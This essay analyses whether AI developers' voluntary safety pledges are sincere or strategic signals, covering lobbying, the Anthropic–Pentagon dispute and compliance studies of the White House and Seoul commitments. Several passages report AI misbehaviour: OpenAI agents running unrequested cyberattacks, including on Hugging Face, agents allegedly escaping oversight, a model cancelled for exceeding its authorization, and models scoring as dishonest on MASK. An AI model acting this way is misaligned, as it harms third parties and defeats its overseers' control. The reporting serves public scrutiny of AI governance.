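Amodei's September call for a slowdown fits both explanations. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A sincere person would respond to such evidence. But Anthropic was also in the lead, and a limit on everyone's pace tends to protect whoever is ahead. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says but puts commercial ambition first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public" (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei could answer that Anthropic needs money to stay at the frontier and influence its rivals.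 That answer would be more convincing if he kept asking for a slowdown after another company took the lead.

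## Are the pledges signals, and to whom?

Outsiders cannot see how much an AI company cares about safety, so they infer it from what the company says and does. Economists call this a signalling problem. On this explanation, developers make pledges because they benefit from being trusted, and they can speed up at the same time because the pledges require little of them. The companies may be sincere, but careful and careless developers have equal reason to appear careful, so an audience needs some way to tell them apart.

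### How a signal separates careful firms from careless ones

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to an AI company, whether or not it deserves the trust, and that publishing a safety policy costs 1, mainly in staff time. A careful company gains 9 by publishing a policy, but a careless company can gain the same 9 by publishing the same text, so both publish. The policy is then cheap talk, because readers can't use it to tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

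Now suppose that a company can let outside auditors in. This costs a careful company 4. It costs a careless one 15, because the auditors would find problems that it would have to fix or explain. The careful company gains 6 by admitting them, while the careless one would lose 5 and refuses. The signal separates the two because

cost to a careful firm < value of being trusted < cost to a careless firm

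A high cost alone does not make a signal informative. If auditors cost both companies 4, both would admit them, and the audience would again learn nothing. A signal can also stop working when trust becomes more valuable. If trust were worth 20, even the careless company would gain 5 by admitting the auditors. As the AI market grows, audiences may therefore need to ask companies for more than they did in 2023.

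Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its promise, and describe four ways of creating that price:

- Tying hands: making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
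- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs: agreeing to keep paying later, for example through continuing checks on AI systems.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models that people can understand more easily.

Most safety pledges are meant to tie a company's hands, which works only if somebody punishes the company for breaking them. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, critics attacked the company, but customers kept buying. According to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion that month to $47 billion by the time it filed draft papers to sell shares. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the promise, but any penalty was small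 compared with the growth.

### What each audience wants to see

Legislators want to know whether they need to pass a law and, if so, what it should require. A pledge can suggest that a law is unnecessary or give them a model to copy. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls the threat of government regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself.

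Customers mostly want models that don't leak their data, make expensive mistakes or let intruders in. They have much less reason to pay for protection against extinction, since a catastrophe would hurt them just as badly even if they had bought from the most careful company. We should therefore expect them to reward safeguards that protect them individually and to ignore most of a safety framework.

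AI researchers are scarce, and many worry about what they are building. Amodei's stories about recruits suggest that a developer that seems responsible can hire them more easily. Once they join, they can see whether the company keeps its promises, so they are harder to fool than any other audience. But candidates choosing between companies know little more than the public, and insiders may not be free to tell them what they have seen.

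Rivals want to know whether a company would really slow down. In an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to, a pledge could persuade rivals to slow down too, but it is unlikely to if the company can rewrite it.

Even an expensive act of restraint can be ambiguous to a rival. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the model generally because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences. A competitor could read this as evidence that Anthropic holds back dangerous models, or as an advertisement that Anthropic was ahead.

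Investors want growth without disasters. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to" Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. A pledge that reassures investors about accidents may worry them if they expect the company to keep it however much growth it gives up.

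Anthropic has repeated its warnings to this audience too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 pages of the company's roughly 300-page prospectus cover threats to the business, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is only weak evidence against the view that Anthropic gives such warnings only to politicians. Shareholders can sue a company that hides serious risks, so even a careless company would have a reason to list them.

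### Safetywashing

A company can give a misleading impression of its safety work without making a false statement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues use the title word for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests, called benchmarks, with their general capabilities. On many benchmarks, models that were more capable or trained with more computing power also tended to score as safer.

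A more capable model will probably do better on a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions, because it knows more, even if its developer has done no extra safety work. Outsiders therefore can't use the score to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The correlation makes a rising score poor evidence of effort, but it does not show that any company set out to mislead people. Some of the improvement may be real, since a model that understands its instructions better should make fewer accidental mistakes. Ren and colleagues propose limiting safety research to goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability. Tests are also more informative when a more capable model would do worse on them without safeguards. For example, a more capable model could give more useful help with a biological weapon unless its developer prevented it.

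### How a pledge can forestall a law

Companies used voluntary promises to influence regulation long before AI. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between companies and citizens who would have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Companies can deter citizens from campaigning by voluntarily doing some of what the law would require.

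Suppose a law would be worth 30 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 10. They would campaign and come out 20 ahead. If companies voluntarily provide protections worth 21, the law would add only 9, less than the campaign would cost, so the citizens would not campaign. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the citizens end up with 21 instead of 20. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation can benefit some people and harm nobody, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

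The bargain is much worse for citizens if companies also lobby. Suppose lobbying raises the cost of a successful campaign from 10 to 25. Protections worth 6 are then enough to deter a campaign, because the law would add only 24, and citizens end up with 6 instead of 20. Pledges and lobbying can therefore support each other, since a company can promise less to avoid a law that is harder to pass.

Citizens can also lose if they overestimate the voluntary protections. If they believe the protections are worth 21 when the true value is 5, they will give up a law that would have left them much better off. This danger is greater with AI than with pollution because AI safeguards have no measure as simple as the toxic chemical releases that Maxwell and colleagues used to test their theory. Using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, they found that companies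 cut their releases as the threat grew.

### Which laws have the companies supported?

If a company intends to keep a pledge, a law requiring the same thing should cost it little and would also bind its rivals. Its position on such laws is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the pledge itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken noticeably different positions:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
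|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which the governor vetoed | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it and argued for federal rules |
| California's SB 53 (2025), now law | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025), now law | Welcomed it when the governor signed it, and asked for a federal law | Did the same |
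| Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) | Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |

The two laws that passed mainly require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI first published a framework in 2023, so the work of writing one is unlikely to explain its reluctance over SB 53. OpenAI reasonably argued that fifty states could pass conflicting rules, but a company may also prefer a pledge to a law because it can change the pledge.

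Anthropic's record is more consistent with sincere pledges. Still, the changes it requested to SB 1047 included limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred, which is when a rule against catastrophes would be most useful. A company that has already paid for safeguards also gains when a law makes its rivals pay for them, so supporting regulation is not much of a sacrifice.

### Lobbying and election money

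OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times reporting in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

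These sums are tiny for the companies. At the rate Anthropic was buying computing power in the third quarter, the amount it spent on lobbying in half a year would have covered less than an hour. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. In June 2026 the president issued an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had reduced the period from 90 days, but does not say which companies were responsible.

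Election spending is larger, and it is easier to interpret because the candidates have known positions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of this money went to super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

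The AI industry funded both sides of the fight over AI regulation. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its campaign to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. A rival network, Public First, says it wants tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

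The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety bill as a state legislator, lost his congressional primary in June. He said afterwards that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. The networks became much more cautious as the public turned against AI, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

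OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against lawmakers who wanted to require companies to make promises like OpenAI's. His donations do not represent the company's official position, and he may object to state laws rather than to safety rules in general. But one would expect such donations if at least some of OpenAI's leaders valued the pledges partly because they were voluntary.

### The delayed release of Claude

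Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than political positions, provided an insincere company would not have made them. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became by far the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

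Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, because the company gave up possible revenue to avoid adding to the race. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes her praise for a competitor more striking. They also thought the signal might not have attracted much attention. That would make it less useful to Anthropic, but it is a reason to think the company was sincere, since a company that only wanted credit would have told more people.

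How much Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude's release is uncertain. Nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, and a young company without a sales force might not have matched ChatGPT's success. The delay also may not have slowed its rivals. Some observers speculate that OpenAI heard about Claude and released ChatGPT sooner as a result.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic made a much more visible sacrifice in 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that it remove two restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion:

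- January: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him three days to accept.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic learns of this the next day.
- 6 March: the Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

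In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not kept up with AI. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered current AI too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but did not reject such weapons in principle.

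The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). If that is true, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier should be able to restrict what the military may lawfully do. A federal appeals court later accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

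Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the Pentagon's designation might put at risk hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from defence-related work, and that the total loss could reach "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A few days earlier, Amodei had reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The two statements are compatible, because customers might leave even if the designation did not legally apply to them. But Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage when seeking relief in court and to play it down when trying to keep customers.

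Other audiences rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, according to Booth. Employees of competing developers signed letters supporting Anthropic, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company to set similar limits. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he would seek the same restrictions. OpenAI gave up much less by agreeing in a memo than Anthropic did by losing a contract.

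These benefits do not make the refusal insincere. Anthropic had to decide before it knew how the public would react, and the government had threatened to blacklist it and to force it to remove the restrictions. A company interested only in revenue could have accepted the new terms and relied on the Pentagon's assurance that it did not want to use Claude in either of the restricted ways. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic cares about these two limits.

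Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is weaker evidence about its pledges on catastrophic risk. The company dropped its pause commitment on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, and two days later it refused his demand, accepting a large loss to keep a different promise. A pause could have lost Anthropic its position in the whole industry, whereas the refusal mainly threatened its business with one customer and that customer's contractors. The public and the company's own staff could also understand the Pentagon's demand at once, while few people could judge whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Both differences fit the signalling explanation, in which a company keeps a pledge while an important audience is watching. They also fit a sincere company that accepts losses for its principles up to a limit.

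The legal outcome is still uncertain. In August a California judge found that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action by two votes to one, under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks it probably will. Meanwhile, a June directive required government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use of their technology, so any developer that copies Anthropic can now expect to lose its government contracts.

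### Are the warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

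The mechanism Sacks describes is plausible, since a rule that cost every company $5 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. But the state laws that Anthropic has supported do not work this way. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and leave startups largely alone.

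Anthropic's warnings have also antagonized the officials it would need to win over for regulatory capture. The company tells investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company could accept this hostility in the hope of influencing a later government, but that would be slow and risky.

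Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation would ruin the industry, but it doesn't show who would benefit from regulation. The charge is most convincing for rules that would make it harder to reach the frontier, such as a licence to train the most capable models or a limit on everyone's pace of development.

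### Did the pledges stall regulation?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, makes almost the opposite charge. He argues that developers persuaded politicians to let them regulate themselves, and has often said that the United States regulates sandwiches more strictly than AI. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, the pledges made a law look less necessary and lobbying made it harder to pass.

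Defenders can reply that the pledges did lead to laws, as Karnofsky and others had hoped. Companies could hardly call practices they had already adopted impossible. But a law modelled on what companies already do may be weaker than one legislators would have written from scratch. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, but lets each developer decide much of what its framework contains.

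Sacks and Tegmark could both be partly right. A company may want laws to bind its rivals but want to be bound only by its own promises, and companies may also differ in what they want. Sacks mainly attacks Anthropic, which has supported several state laws, while Tegmark's charge fits OpenAI's record better.

Timing offers a rough test of Tegmark's view. If developers pledge safety to prevent regulation, their pledges should strengthen when laws seem likely and weaken when the threat fades. The main pledges date from 2023 and 2024, when governments were seriously considering new rules. Developers began loosening them in early 2025, after a US administration much less interested in regulation took office. But competition was also intensifying, which could have had the same effect, and developers loosened their policies even as the European Union's rules for their models were about to take effect.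 To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare companies with similar rivals but different prospects of regulation. That comparison would not work well because there are too few frontier developers and many of the same governments regulate them.

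## How far have developers kept their voluntary pledges?

A pledge can win trust or head off a law only while people expect the company to keep it. Developers have done much of what they promised, especially where the work took few resources or was useful to them anyway. They have also rewritten or reinterpreted many of their more demanding promises. Outsiders have proved few outright breaches, partly because they can see little of what happens inside the companies.

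Four different things can look like a broken promise:

- Breach: the company acts against a pledge while it is in force.
- Reinterpretation: the company says that the wording does not cover the case.
- Revision: the company changes the wording before the duty falls due.
- Lack of information: the company may have kept the pledge, but outsiders cannot tell.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues examined how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%,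 and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Even the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies would have earned some of their points even if they hadn't signed.

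Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Develop AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
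| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two figures for model weights because it scores one company, Palantir, inconsistently. The 17% in the abstract is based on a score of zero for Palantir, while the 23% in the detailed results is based on full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

Some of the scores are probably too generous. Companies that made no images or audio automatically got the points for labelling them, while the eight that did make them averaged 84%. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

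Other scores are probably too low. A company has good reasons not to publish details of how it guards its model weights, so a zero there is weak evidence that it broke its pledge. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, but the commitments applied only to sufficiently powerful new models and may not have covered all of those flagships.

Missing evidence is a stronger sign that a company did not keep a commitment when the company had promised to publish that evidence or had another reason to. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations. A company that pays outsiders to find flaws also has to publicize the reward. Half the companies scored zero on the commitment covering these rewards, and most of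 that half probably had no such scheme for their AI models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies develop AI, whether or not they have pledged to do so. For the summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

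| Company | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Plans for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

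Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment, while OpenAI added an exception for cases where rivals are less careful. Reviewers thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. One reviewer said that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

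The Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Its chair, Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that opposed such a ban could therefore lose credit even if it had kept all its promises.

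Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, a practice that lets customers build in their own safety controls. Such objections are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the companies' policies.

### The Seoul commitments

Publishing a safety framework was one of the easiest promises to check, because the sixteen companies that signed the commitments in Seoul in May 2024 had to do it before the summit in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, including two of the four later ones. They list six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation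 Institute and Zhipu. They do not place IBM or Samsung in either group.

Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which all signed in 2024, missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. These are among the clearest breaches of any AI safety pledge, although they have attracted much less attention than disputes involving OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu in mid-2026. xAI published a draft in February 2025, but its full version came six months late.

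A company could keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a very weak one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, the non-profit that Campos founded, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

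These grades measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also depend heavily on the criteria. Meta ranks slightly above Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also considered conduct such as safety research. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often used when describing serious steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Outside checks on the firmer promises are also rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is because most frameworks are new, little information is public and standard external audits are lacking.

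### How companies rewrite their frameworks

Companies can often change an inconvenient promise before they have to act on it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. The companies had weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that changed in substance. In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the figure was 30 out of 32.

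The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, just under half of all changes loosened a framework. But a new promise to write a report does not necessarily make up for a weaker promise to stop. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more than it loosened, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta had retreated from its commitment to pause.

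Companies also tended to be less open about the changes that favored them. Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or list of changes would have learned what had happened to each commitment, and found that for 64% of changes the reader would not. In about half of these cases the company mentioned the general subject but did not explain the change, and in the rest it mentioned neither. Companies failed to explain 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that tightened one.

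For example, Google DeepMind had described one capability threshold partly in terms of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. In the next version, the company replaced the number and dates with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while saying in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less reliable than the finding that most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes deliberately. The people who write announcements may just be more interested in what they have added.

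Companies can also choose which of their promises become legally binding. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says that the new document defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic broke no promise, but its most demanding commitments did not become legally binding.

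### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI pledges in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model it rates "high" for a dangerous ability until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote in the safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as high in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

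According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project complained that some of these protections were missing. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra protections were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

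Gallagher reports that OpenAI had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. When the company was unsure of the model's hacking ability, it assumed the worst, but it did not do the same for autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the framework's wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI explained its reading in the report it released with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. Its conduct is best described as reinterpreting the framework. If OpenAI's critics are right about the wording, it also breached the framework, but no independent body was responsible for deciding this before the release.

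In July, after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran tests of such agents under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. These allegations are unproven, but the lawsuit could bring out internal records that would help settle them.

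### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A more recent complaint depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of danger, including loss of human control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each kind. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for the next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

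OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework and given GPT-6 Astra the highest possible rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that these assessments have no category for loss of control, so they could not fully replace the missing tiers.

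OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute is about whether it also had to publish them. If it never assigned them, it breached its own framework. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so this promise was no longer purely voluntary.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

Google's framework commits it to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes that on 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that it had run extra tests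 and that they had confirmed the model's safety.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, with separate safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading, but Google may still have done the evaluations it promised. Outsiders cannot tell, because Google did not publish the additional results when it released Deep Think.

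xAI made a promise that was much easier to check. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher calls this ignoring the rules and argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts independently, as coding models often do. Unless the framework itself exempted coding models, this was a breach. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

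Stelling and colleagues also mention that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing the model and its safety tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. They add that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for cyber ability in xAI's draft framework, which xAI left out of the final version published the following month. Removing them was not a breach, because they had appeared only in a draft.

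### Promises that companies kept at a cost

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), meaning that it sometimes did things nobody had authorized it to do.

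OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models before release, and testing does little good if the company releases models that fail. In this case, it gave up a planned release and told the public why. This is an exception to the pattern Gallagher had described earlier in the year, in which developers set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and releasing a model that had failed tests of this kind could have seriously damaged its business.

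Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were also costly, but the company narrowed the security standard in the month it was due to meet that standard, so it kept part of its promise and revised the rest. It lost a Pentagon contract over its limits on military use, but those limits did not restrict how fast it could build new models.

### Do vague or expensive pledges fare worse?

The expensive pledges have generally fared worse, although the pattern has exceptions. The costs in this table are rough judgements:

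| Pledge | Wording | Cost to the company | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what models can do | Fairly precise | Very low; also useful for marketing | All 16 White House signatories did it |
| Publish safety evaluations | Fairly precise | Moderate; may reveal problems | 5 of 16 did it |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | Low | None of the 16 showed enough evidence |
| Publish a safety framework | Precise | Low | At least 12 of 20 Seoul signatories did it |
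| Add safeguards at a threshold | Varies | Moderate to high | Anthropic did it in 2025; critics say OpenAI did not in 2026 |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Varies | Potentially very high | Four leading developers weakened it |

The best explanation for why developers loosened their promises to pause is how burdensome those promises could be to keep. In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies would easily discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Leading developers have since loosened the promises that could burden them most, but still publish frameworks and test results. This fits the explanations based on competition and investors, which both predict that a company will give up the pledges that would slow it down most.

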